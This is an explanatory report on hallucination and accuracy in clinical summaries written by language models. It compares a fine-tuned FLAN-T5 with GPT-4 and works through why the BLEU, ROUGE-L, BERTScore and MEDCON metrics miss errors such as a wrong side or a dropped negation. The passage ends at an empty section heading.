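# Accuracy and hallucination in clinical note summaries written by language models, and how a fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model compares with GPT-4

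## Clinical summaries, the two kinds of model and the kinds of error

Clinical text summarisation means condensing part of a patient's record into a text that a doctor, or sometimes the patient, can act on. Doctors have long written these summaries themselves. For example, a radiologist ends a report with a line or two on the important findings, and a hospital doctor summarises a ten-day stay for whoever sees the patient next. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now draft such summaries, and hospitals have begun to use them. The drafts read fluently even when they are wrong, so a reader cannot tell from the prose alone which sentences the record supports.

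Models also differ greatly in size and kind. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, tested eight of them at Stanford, including FLAN-T5 and GPT-4. FLAN-T5 is an open model with 2.7 billion parameters that a hospital can retrain on its own computers, while GPT-4 is a commercial model whose size OpenAI has not published. Both now belong to an earlier generation, but hospitals still have to choose between a small specialized model and a large general one.

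### What the models summarise

Researchers usually give the length of a text in tokens, the chunks into which software cuts text before a model processes it. A token is often a whole word, sometimes a piece of one. The datasets that Van Veen and colleagues used show how far the tasks differ:

| Source note | Summary | Average source length (tokens) | Average summary length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
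| Findings of a chest X-ray (two datasets) | Impression | 52 and 75 | 14 and 22 |
| Findings of a CT or MRI scan | Impression | 160 | 61 |
| Patient's written question | One short question | 83 | 14 |
| Progress note from intensive care | Problem list | 1,013 | 23 |
| Doctor-patient conversation | Assessment and plan | 1,512 | 211 |

The findings section of a radiology report describes the images in detail, and the impression gives the conclusions a treating doctor needs. A progress note is the running record of a hospital patient's condition, with many dates and test results, and the problem list reduces it to a few ranked diagnoses. AI scribes are products that perform the conversation task by recording a consultation and drafting the visit note from it.

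The discharge summary is much harder to fit into such a table because it covers a whole hospital stay. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation*, collected 607,872 notes from 11,001 admissions at a Chicago hospital, or about 55 notes per stay. In a second, public dataset, the longest stay had 1,233 notes. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by leaving out long stays. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) excluded every admission whose notes exceeded 7,600 tokens. The notes for the remaining test patients averaged 2,078 words, about the same length as the doctors' own discharge summaries (2,081 words), which may have included information that appeared in none of the notes.

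Research has focused more on short documents than on long ones. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, of which 17 worked on radiology reports and only three set out to generate the hospital course, the narrative part of a discharge summary. A good result on a 52-token X-ray report is weak evidence that a model can accurately summarize the notes from a week in hospital.

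### How each kind of model produces a summary

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Its context length is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can take in at once. FLAN-T5's context length was 512 tokens in the Stanford tests, so an average progress note would not fit. GPT-4's was 32,768 tokens and later 128,000. GPT-5, released in August 2025, handles up to 400,000 tokens, of which 272,000 can be input, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

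FLAN-T5 is a sequence-to-sequence model with an encoder and a decoder. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe the original T5 design in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The software first turns each token of the source note into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes every token's vector with those of all the others, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so that the vector for "left" comes to include the information that it describes "calf". The decoder generates the summary one token at a time, using the tokens it has already produced and, through a second attention operation, the encoder's output for the note. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and appends it, stopping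 when it reaches an end marker. The encoder's output contains a separate vector for each input token, and the decoder can use all of them. Van Veen and colleagues write that the encoder compresses the input into a vector of fixed size, which is true of some older designs but not of T5.

GPT-4 is a general-purpose chat model with only a decoder. Its prompt is one continuous text containing the instruction ("summarise these findings"), any examples and the note itself. The model extends this text one token at a time, basing each token only on the text before it. OpenAI did not build GPT-4 specifically for summarising; it summarises because the prompt instructs it to.

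The architecture probably accounts for little of the difference between the two. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained both types from scratch with the same modern recipe, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models did better before any training on instructions, especially when the prompt held few or no examples, but after that training the two types performed about equally well. The encoder-decoder design also doesn't require a short context like FLAN-T5's 512 tokens, a limit that reflects that particular model and when it was built. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) tested small encoder-decoder models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

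Context length has mattered a good deal for long hospital stays. At NYU Langone Health, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The notes did not fit in the models' context, so the tool summarised each note, then each day, then the changes between days, and used those to write the hospital course. These summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. Newer models with longer contexts make the workaround unnecessary. Landes and colleagues argue that even two million tokens would not hold the longest admissions. That seems too strong, because 1,233 notes as long as the average progress note in the table would come to about 1.25 million tokens. Even when the text fits, Barolo notes that models do worse when the context is full and tend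 to give less weight to material in the middle.

Both kinds of model choose tokens by probability, and a probable sentence can be false. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, identify training as one cause. Training rewards a model for matching the words of a reference summary, whether or not the source supports them. If the reference contains facts that aren't in the source, as discharge summaries may, the model learns to add such facts too. Researchers can make the choice of token less random by lowering a setting called temperature, and Van Veen and colleagues got their best scores at the lowest value they tried. A lower temperature makes the output more predictable, but it doesn't make a likely error less likely.

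### Adapting a model to the task

A model with only general training can summarise a radiology report, but often in the wrong style or at the wrong length. Only one of the two main remedies changes the model.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task, in this case source notes paired with reference summaries. At each position in a reference summary, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The software measures how low a probability the correct token received and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Over hundreds or thousands of pairs, the model comes to write more like the people who wrote the references, including their bad habits.

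Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory. For a model with 65 billion parameters the figure is more than 780 gigabytes, by the account of Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, whose method brings it below 48, within reach of a single professional graphics card. QLoRA works in three steps:

1. It compresses the original weights to 4 bits each, so that every weight takes one of 16 possible values, scaled separately for each small block of weights. These weights stay frozen.
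2. Beside each large weight matrix *W* it places two thin matrices, *L*₁ and *L*₂, stored at higher precision. Where the layer used to compute *XW* from its input *X*, it now computes *XW* + *sXL*₁*L*₂, with *s* a fixed scaling number.
3. Training adjusts only *L*₁ and *L*₂. The software expands the frozen weights back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs them, but never updates them.

The saving comes from the shape of the added matrices. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million weights, while two matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 hold 16,000 in total. Dettmers and colleagues tested models including T5 and found that tuning them this way matched full fine-tuning. Van Veen and colleagues used QLoRA for all the fine-tuning in their study.

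In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples, each a source note with its summary, into the prompt before the new note, and the model continues the pattern. For each new note, Van Veen and colleagues used software to find the notes in the training set closest to it in meaning, and used those as the examples. The method needs only a handful of examples and works on models whose weights are secret. GPT-4's weights were secret at the time of that study, so QLoRA could not be used on it. The examples and the new note must all fit in the model's context window. At the average lengths in the table, FLAN-T5's 512-token window can hold about six of the shorter chest X-ray reports with their impressions, plus the new report, but not one complete progress note.

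### Hallucination, inaccuracy and omission

Take an invented note:

> Woman, 58. Two days of swelling in the left calf. Allergic to penicillin. Ultrasound: clot in the left popliteal vein. Apixaban started.

The popliteal vein runs behind the knee, and apixaban is a blood thinner. A model returns this summary:

> Woman of 58 with two days of swelling in the left calf. Ultrasound showed a clot in the right popliteal vein. Apixaban started. Haematology appointment in two weeks.

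| In the note | In the summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 58 | Woman of 58 | None |
| Left calf swollen for two days | Left calf swollen for two days | None |
| Clot in the left popliteal vein | Clot in the right popliteal vein | Inaccuracy |
| Apixaban started | Apixaban started | None |
| Allergic to penicillin | – | Omission |
| – | Haematology appointment in two weeks | Hallucination |

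An inaccuracy changes a fact in the note, a hallucination adds one that the note does not support, and an omission leaves out something clinically relevant. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) classed an error as an inaccuracy if the correct value appeared somewhere in the note and as a hallucination if it did not. They found all three kinds of error in GPT-4's summaries. One summary reported a negative bedside examination as positive, another added follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that nobody had mentioned, and a third left out a cut on the patient's left side.

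Precision is the share of the summary's statements that are true, judged here against the note. Recall is the share of the note's relevant facts that the summary keeps. Three of the flawed summary's five statements are correct, so its precision is 60%. Its recall is also 60% if all five facts in the note count as relevant, because it omits the allergy and puts the clot in the wrong leg. Deleting the invented appointment raises precision to 75% and leaves recall unchanged. Restoring the allergy raises recall to 80%. The inaccuracy about the leg lowers both measures because a false statement has replaced a needed one.

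If the summary is shortened to "Woman of 58, apixaban started," it has no hallucinations and its precision is 100%, but recall drops to 40%. The next doctor would not learn that there was a clot. A hallucination rate on its own therefore favors summaries that include little. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found the same trade-off, with longer notes having fewer omissions but more false additions. Most of the drop in omissions came from switching to a larger model that wrote longer notes, so length may not fully explain it.

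Real errors do not always fit clearly into one category. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes already on the market, describes a note that recorded a heart tracing as performed when the clinician was only arranging one, and another that changed "yesterday" to a specific calendar date. Papers also use the terms differently. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* illustrates hallucination with a summary that calls the narrowing of a heart valve "severe" instead of "moderate", which this report would call an inaccuracy. Maynez and colleagues use "hallucination" for both kinds of error, calling it intrinsic when it distorts what the source contains and extrinsic when it adds to the source.

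Studies also disagree about whether inferences count as hallucinations. Suppose the summary of the invented note had said "deep vein thrombosis". The note never uses the phrase, but any doctor would infer it from a clot in the popliteal vein. Van Veen and colleagues count something as a hallucination only if a reader cannot infer it from the input, so they would accept the phrase. The prompt for the automatic checker in *AgenticSum* (2026) forbids clinical knowledge and plausible inference, so the checker could well flag it. The same summaries can get quite different hallucination rates under the two rules.

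### Faithful to the note, true of the patient

So far, the note has been the standard for judging summaries. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) defines a summary as faithful if the source document supports its facts. This definition does not cover whether those facts are true of the patient.

A statement in a summary can be true even if the source doesn't support it, and a statement the source supports can be false. Maynez and colleagues, who studied news summaries, give the example of a model that added the year 2016 to a summary of an article about a London election. The year was correct, but the article did not give it. They were willing to accept additions of that kind, though over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. In a medical record, an unsupported statement is harder to excuse even when it is correct,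 because the next reader cannot trace it.

Conversely, a summary can faithfully repeat a mistake in the note. If the ultrasound in the invented example really showed a clot in the right leg and the doctor typed "left", the flawed summary names the correct leg by accident, and a faithful one would say "left". *MEDEC* (2024), a test set for finding errors in clinical notes, cites an American survey in which one in five patients who had read a note reported a mistake in it, and 40% of those who reported one thought it serious. Respondents in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted to copying earlier text into new notes and forgetting to update it, which spreads errors within the chart before any model is involved. A study that checks summaries only against the notes will miss all the errors that come from the notes themselves, so when the notes are wrong, its error rate understates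 how often summaries are wrong about the patient.

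## Scoring a summary against one written by a clinician

The easiest way to grade a model's summary doesn't use the source note. Software compares the summary with a reference summary that a clinician wrote for the same patient, and gives a higher score the more similar they are. Van Veen and colleagues at Stanford used four such scores. BLEU and ROUGE-L count shared words, BERTScore uses vectors to compare meanings, and MEDCON compares medical concepts. Their figures run from 0 to 100, while the formulas below run from 0 to 1.

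None of the four scores measures whether a statement is true. A high score is evidence of accuracy only if the clinician's summary is accurate and the score reflects clinically important differences between the two summaries.

### How the four scores work

Suppose a radiologist's impression reads "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space, which can collapse the lung. One model writes the same words but with "left" instead of "right". Another writes "Minor fluid around right lung, pneumothorax absent", which is correct. A useful metric should give the second summary a higher score.

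BLEU comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed it as an automatic measure of quality. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated phrase earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so writing "effusion effusion effusion" gains nothing. Precision alone would favor very short summaries, so a brevity penalty (BP) marks down any summary shorter than its reference. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

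BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the summary's length *c* is at least the reference's length *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the "left" summary matches the reference on five of its six single words, three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1 and the summary's BLEU is (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or about 0.54. The correct paraphrase shares "right" and "pneumothorax" with the reference but no two neighboring words, so *p*₂ is zero and the whole product is zero. Researchers usually make such zeros less likely by adding up the matches over a whole test set before multiplying.

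ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the reference *m* and the summary *n*, then

recall = *L*/*m*, precision = *L*/*n*, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*L*/(*m* + *n*)

F1 is a kind of average that stays low unless both precision and recall are high. The "left" summary shares five words in order with the reference and scores 10/12, or 0.83. The paraphrase shares two and scores 4/13, or 0.31. In a 2025 review of how researchers grade medical summaries, *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues call ROUGE-L the current standard among automatic scores for summarization.

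BERTScore gives credit for paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that if the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their method runs both texts through BERT, an encoder model, to get a vector for each token. The software then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the measure of similarity. For reference vectors **x**ᵢ and summary vectors **y**ⱼ, all scaled to length 1,

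recall = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ (**x**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ) and precision = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ (**x**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as before. "Minor" can now match "small", and "absent" can match "no". But "left" can also match "right", because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence and so tend to have similar vectors. If their similarity were 0.9 and the other five words matched perfectly, the summary with the wrong side would score (5 + 0.9)/6, or about 0.98.

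BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale. Van Veen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise chest X-ray reports, prompting it first as a medical expert and then as a wizard in Middle Earth. BLEU fell from 11.1 to 4.3, but BERTScore fell only from 90.5 to 89.7. Zhang and colleagues, who developed BERTScore, noticed the narrow range and suggested replacing each score *S* with (*S* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences. Rescaling makes the gaps easier to read but doesn't change the ranking.

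MEDCON first appeared in a paper by Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, which also supplied the doctor-patient conversations for the Stanford study. It relies on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a database from the US National Library of Medicine that links different names for the same thing, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" lead to one entry. Software searches each text for names in the database and collects the matching concepts into a set. With *C*ᵣ for the reference's set and *C*ₛ for the summary's,

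precision = |*C*ᵣ ∩ *C*ₛ| / |*C*ₛ| and recall = |*C*ᵣ ∩ *C*ₛ| / |*C*ᵣ|

MEDCON is an F1 score that counts only concepts from certain UMLS groups: anatomy, chemicals and drugs, devices, disorders, genes and molecular sequences, phenomena, and physiology. UMLS classifies "left" and "right" on their own as spatial concepts, in the Concepts & Ideas group, which MEDCON excludes. The reference and the "left" summary therefore both reduce to {pleural effusion, pneumothorax}, and the summary scores a perfect 1.0 despite naming the wrong side.

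MEDCON would register the change of side only if the software matched a longer name that includes the side, such as "right lung", which has its own anatomical entry. Whether it does so for an effusion depends on the UMLS edition and the matching settings. The list also omits procedures and quantities, so an invented operation or a tenfold error in a dose can leave the MEDCON score unchanged.

Negation is a bigger gap. Yim and colleagues mention in a footnote that MEDCON ignores assertion status, which is whether the text says the patient has a condition, doesn't have it or might have it. MEDCON therefore counts "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" as the same concept. *DischargeSim* (2025), a benchmark for conversations with patients who are leaving hospital, uses a close relative of MEDCON and presents it as a measure of factuality. That label is too strong, because the method compares only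 which concepts appear in a text and its reference, not what either says about them.

The table gives hand-calculated scores for the two summaries and for two more faulty ones. The MEDCON column assumes that the software finds no entry specifying the effusion's side, and that it finds only "right lung" and "pneumothorax" in the paraphrase.

| Summary | Fault | BLEU | ROUGE-L | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
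| Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | Wrong side | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Small right pleural effusion. Pneumothorax. | Reports a pneumothorax that the patient doesn't have | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Small right pleural effusion. | Omits the absence of pneumothorax | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Minor fluid around right lung, pneumothorax absent. | None | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The only correct and complete summary ranks last in every column. The summary that dropped the word "no" has the best ROUGE-L score, although it is arguably the most dangerous of the four.

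### What a useless note can score

Yim and colleagues found similar trouble with full visit notes, even though real differences can show more easily in longer texts than in the extreme case of six words. They scored some deliberately crude methods alongside proper models on 40 test conversations. One crude method found the earlier patient whose conversation had the most similar medical concepts and reused that patient's note unchanged.

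| Method | ROUGE-L | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|
| Another patient's note | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| The whole conversation, copied out | 30.6 | 55.7 |
| BART, fine-tuned separately for each part of the note | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 57.8 |

A note about the wrong patient came within two points of ChatGPT on ROUGE-L, presumably because visit notes share so many headings and stock phrases. That note scored poorly on MEDCON, but an unsummarised copy of the conversation, which mentions nearly every concept that belongs in the note, scored almost as well as GPT-4. Reporting both kinds of score therefore catches more failures than reporting either alone.

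BART, a sequence-to-sequence model like FLAN-T5, beat GPT-4 on ROUGE-L after fine-tuning but trailed it by almost ten points on MEDCON. Yim and colleagues attribute BART's ROUGE scores to what it learned from the training notes, such as the exact section headers and the usual wording of a normal examination. GPT-4 had seen no examples of the format. A fine-tuned model can therefore lead on word overlap partly because it has learned the house style, which matters when comparing FLAN-T5 with GPT-4.

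Scores also can't be compared across tasks. In the Stanford study, GPT-4 had a BLEU of 46.0 on one set of chest X-ray reports and 3.4 on problem lists written from progress notes. The gap doesn't show how much worse the problem lists were, because BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. Chest X-ray impressions use a small stock of phrases, whereas two doctors could easily word or order the few short diagnoses in a problem list differently.

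BERTScore also has trouble with long texts. The standard BERT model accepts at most 512 tokens, so Yim and colleagues had to split each visit note into four parts before they could use BERTScore. A 2,000-word discharge summary would also need to be split, or scored using an encoder with a longer context.

### How closely the scores follow physicians' judgements

BLEU became accepted because it agreed with human judges of translation. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), BLEU's inventors and two colleagues had 20 people rate translations from Chinese on a five-point scale. The correlation with BLEU was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual ones (1 would be perfect agreement). But these correlations were between average scores for five translators (three programs and two people), each averaged over 50 sentences. Averaging cancels much of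 the random variation in the scores of single sentences, and it is easier to rank a few translators of different ability than to say which of two sentences is better.

The scores agree far less with physicians' ratings of individual summaries, and a physician has to rely on one summary at a time. In the Stanford reader study, physicians compared GPT-4's summary with the expert's on a five-point scale for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Van Veen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.2 between these ratings and the four scores. BERTScore and MEDCON correlated most strongly with correctness. BLEU correlated most strongly with completeness and least with conciseness, which makes sense because a longer text has more chances to overlap with the reference and avoids the brevity penalty. A correlation of 0.2 means that the ranking by score accounts for about 4% of the variation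 in the ranking by physicians.

That figure shows how closely the automatic scores correlate with the size of the physicians' preference, not with the quality of the summaries. The scores measure how similar two summaries are, while the physicians judged which was better. If GPT-4's summary were identical to the expert's, every score would be 100 and the preference would be zero. If it were much better or much worse, the texts would have to differ, so the score would drop as the preference grew. Van Veen and colleagues therefore ignored the direction of the preference, and they flipped the sign of the correlation so that agreement shows as a positive number.

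The choice is logical, but it leaves open the most useful question, which is whether a higher-scoring summary is more likely to be correct. A summary that fixed the expert's mistake counts the same as one that introduced a new mistake. The result shows only a slight tendency for physicians to rate summaries that resembled the expert's as about equal to it in quality. Ties may also have lowered the correlation. One of the five physicians who read the patient questions rated every pair equal on correctness, and ratings that never vary can't correlate with anything. All the rated model summaries came from GPT-4, so the 0.2 correlation is not direct evidence about FLAN-T5.

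Work on newer models fits the same split between averages and single texts. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports expert ratings for six open models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. There were no reference summaries, so the software compared each summary with the source record. Average BERTScores ranked the models in the same order as the experts' relevance ratings, with two tied at the top on 0.77. Those two had hallucination ratings of 0.70 and 0.90. The paper describes the automatic scores as poorly suited to its task, partly because any summary shares few words with a much longer record.

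A pilot study, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, found that BERTScore matched expert opinion considerably better than language models acting as judges did. BERTScore may therefore be a fair guide to which model writes more relevant summaries, but still a poor guide to whether a particular summary contains invented information.

### When the reference is wrong

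All four scores treat the reference as the right answer, but Van Veen and colleagues found hallucinations in 12% of the experts' summaries and altered facts in another 4%. One expert had confused left and right in a radiology report, and another had listed a urinary tract infection that the progress note did not support. Repeating either mistake would have earned a model a higher score than getting the fact right.

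A statement in a reference can be correct even if the findings don't support it. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, which the model isn't given. Suppose the reference is "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged from prior. No pneumothorax." The summary "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." contains only what is in the findings and has a ROUGE-L of 0.80. A model that adds "unchanged from prior" without evidence scores 1.0, though it would have added the same phrase if the effusion had doubled. Van Veen and colleagues told their physicians to disregard such phrases in the experts' summaries, but the automatic scores counted them.

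A fine-tuned model learns the writing habits of the clinicians who wrote its reference summaries, so it may add "unchanged from prior", which raises its score on a test set from the same hospital. GPT-4 can learn to do the same from examples in its prompt, though a prompt contains far fewer examples than a fine-tuning set.

References also leave things out. For one progress note, GPT-4 correctly listed low blood pressure and anemia, which the expert had missed. Correct words that aren't in the reference lower precision as much as false ones do.

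Unsupported details can be removed from the references, but this takes manual work. The notes in ACI-BENCH began as marketing demonstrations and contained vital signs, examination findings and statements that the patient agreed with the plan, none of which came up in the conversation. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked such passages for removal. Afterwards, 95% of the sentences in a sample of the notes could be traced to the conversation, compared with 84% in notes from 163 real family-medicine visits (some of the remainder were only headings). The annotators deliberately kept some unsupported details, such as the type of a patient's diabetes, where removing them would have spoiled the note. An automatic system wrote the first drafts of the notes and experts corrected them, so the references may still resemble machine prose, and scoring against them may favor models that write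 like that system.

The Stanford study took its reference summaries for radiology reports and progress notes from routine care. Flaws in such references mattered less when models were poor, because most differences between a model's summary and the reference were the model's errors. As models improve, more of the differences are harmless rewordings or corrections, so a score based on resemblance to the reference becomes less informative just when people want to compare good models.

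### The case for keeping the scores

Human ratings also have problems, several of which BLEU's inventors listed in 2002. Rating committees change, their criteria are vague, and nobody can say whether a 4 out of 5 in one study equals a 6 out of 7 in another. An automatic score takes seconds to compute, and the references only have to be written once. Running the same software on the same texts next year will give the same score.

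In the Stanford study, ten physicians, five to each task, compared 300 pairs of summaries, which came to 1,500 readings for a single model. The automatic scores covered eight models, six datasets and many different numbers of examples in the prompt, with up to 250 notes for each combination. That is more than physicians could realistically read. The scores are useful for finding large failures, like the wizard prompt, and for narrowing a long list of candidates to a few that people can examine.

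Too many studies rely on automatic scores alone. Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that 10 used only automatic scores, six analyzed the models' failures, and one looked at risks to patients. They call for more robust evaluation before anyone relies on the results in a clinic.

Croxford and colleagues read 130 papers in full and reached a similar view. The older automatic scores often miss hallucinations, cannot measure clinical reasoning or relevance, and return a single number that doesn't show what went wrong. They recommend combining these scores with ratings by trained experts, and see most promise in language models that learn to grade as experts do, though this approach has its own difficulties. They also note that many human rating schemes come with no evidence that they measure what they should, and that some studies relied on a single rater.

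Van Veen and colleagues suggest that teams who cannot get physicians to review summaries use BLEU or ROUGE-L as a guide to completeness, and BERTScore or MEDCON as a guide to correctness. Correlations of about 0.2, computed without regard to which summary was better, are weak support for that advice. MEDCON is an especially odd guide to correctness because a summary can get a perfect score while reporting a disease the reference rules out.

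## The Stanford benchmark of a fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4

The Stanford study compared FLAN-T5 with GPT-4 only on automatic scores. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues tested both models and six others on six sets of clinical texts. They reported the results in a 2023 preprint, *Clinical Text Summarization*, and published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in April 2024. GPT-4 scored highest overall when its prompt included enough examples. FLAN-T5 was generally the best open model after fine-tuning, and it was most competitive with GPT-4 on BLEU.

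### Eight models and six datasets

| Model | Parameters | Context length (tokens) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 2.7 billion | 512 | Encoder-decoder, open |
| FLAN-UL2 | 20 billion | 2,048 | Encoder-decoder, open |
| Alpaca, Med-Alpaca, Vicuna | 7 billion each | 2,048 | Decoder-only, open |
| Llama-2 | 7 and 13 billion | 4,096 | Decoder-only, open |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 16,384 | Decoder-only, commercial |
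| GPT-4 | Not published | 32,768 | Decoder-only, commercial |

Alpaca, Med-Alpaca and Vicuna are derived from Llama, Meta's family of open models. The team mostly used the 7-billion-parameter versions because it found the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 only marginally better than the 7-billion one.

FLAN-T5 is Google's T5 with extra training in following instructions. Google released it in five sizes and lists none of them at 2.7 billion parameters. The Stanford figure probably refers to the nearest size, FLAN-T5 XL, without the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Google rounds XL's size to 3 billion parameters. By its published configuration, XL's 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers hold about 2.72 billion, and the tables add another 0.13 billion.

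The six datasets differ even more in size than in length:

| Dataset | Contents | Texts | Test set | Left for training or examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i | Chest X-ray reports from Indiana | 3,400 | 250 | 2,900 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital | 128,000 | 250 | 127,500 |
| MIMIC-III | CT and MRI reports from the same hospital's intensive care patients | 67,000 | 250 | 66,500 |
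| MeQSum | Patients' questions to the US National Library of Medicine | 1,200 | 250 | 700 |
| ProbSum | Intensive care progress notes, taken from MIMIC-III | 755 | 250 | 255 |
| ACI-Bench | Doctor-patient conversations | 126 | 100 | 26 |

The approximate figures in the last column allow for a validation set, used to check progress during fine-tuning, that is as large as the test set. The exception is ACI-Bench, which is too small for a validation set. Three of the six datasets come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, so the benchmark covers fewer ways of writing a medical note than one might expect from six datasets.

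### Fine-tuning the open models and prompting GPT-4

Van Veen and colleagues fine-tuned the open models with QLoRA, adding its matrices to the attention layers. They went through the training data five times, updating the matrices after every 24 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily from 0.001 to 0.0001 after a warm-up of 100 steps. Training ran on one Nvidia Quadro RTX 8000, a graphics card that fits in an ordinary workstation.

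Those settings allow little training on the smaller datasets. Five passes through about 700 patient questions, in batches of 24, give roughly 146 updates, and the first 100 are warm-up. On Open-i, the same settings give about 600 updates. FLAN-T5 might therefore have improved with longer training on the patient questions, though the team tried several learning rates and schedules before choosing these.

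GPT-4 instead learned from examples in its prompt, which were the training notes most similar to each test note. The team measured similarity with PubMedBERT, an encoder trained on medical papers. They started with one example and kept doubling the number, stopping before the prompts for more than 1% of the test notes exceeded the model's context window.

If every note were of average length, GPT-4 could take 256 examples from Open-i, or 16 progress notes with their problem lists. The real limits were probably lower, because some notes are much longer than average.

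Every prompt told the model that it was a knowledgeable medical professional and then gave an instruction for the task. The model had to summarize a patient's question as one question of at most 15 words, and a progress note as three to seven problems in order of importance. Prompts with examples also included the line "Use the provided examples to guide word choice," which probably helped on BLEU and ROUGE-L. The fine-tuned models got neither that line nor any examples, since they had already learned the usual wording in training.

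### What the scores showed

Med-Alpaca is a version of Alpaca trained further on medical questions and answers. This training made it better at answering medical questions, but it summarised worse than Alpaca on most combinations of dataset and number of examples. Van Veen and colleagues concluded that a model has to learn the task as well as the field. They then dropped both models early in the study, partly because Alpaca was already considered weaker than Vicuna and Llama-2.

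Van Veen and colleagues compared the remaining open models on Open-i and on the patient questions, because training on short texts takes less compute. On Open-i, FLAN-T5 scored best both after fine-tuning and with a single example in the prompt. The team was surprised that it beat FLAN-UL2, a newer model from the same family with more than seven times as many parameters. Its lead over Llama-2 was less clear, and they wrote that Llama-2 was often comparable.

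The evidence that FLAN-T5 is the best fine-tuned model therefore comes from two datasets of short texts, where a 512-token context is not a disadvantage. The result against FLAN-UL2 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the team reports one set of training settings for all the models, and settings that suit a small model may not suit one with 20 billion parameters.

Almost every model improved when its prompt included one example instead of none. For the better open models, fine-tuning usually worked better than prompting with one example. With more examples, prompting did better than fine-tuning on most scores for both sets of chest X-ray reports.

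GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored much higher than the open models on MEDCON once they had enough examples. The team also calculated win rates, the share of test notes on which one model's summary scores higher than another's, and GPT-4 had the best overall. FLAN-T5 was more competitive on BLEU than on the scores meant to capture meaning, and the team inferred that it was better at matching word choice than content. BART showed the same pattern on ACI-Bench after fine-tuning. A win rate ignores margins, so a model could win most comparisons by a point and still have the lower average because of a few very bad summaries.

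The open encoder-decoder models did better than the open decoder-only ones on radiology reports but worse on patient questions and progress notes. Van Veen and colleagues suggest that decoder-only models handle varied text better. They measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which was 0.08 to 0.11 for the radiology datasets, 0.15 for progress notes and 0.21 for patient questions. This is a rough measure, because the ratio tends to fall as a body of text gets longer. FLAN-T5's short context could explain its poor results on progress notes equally well.

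### Specialised systems that scored higher than GPT-4

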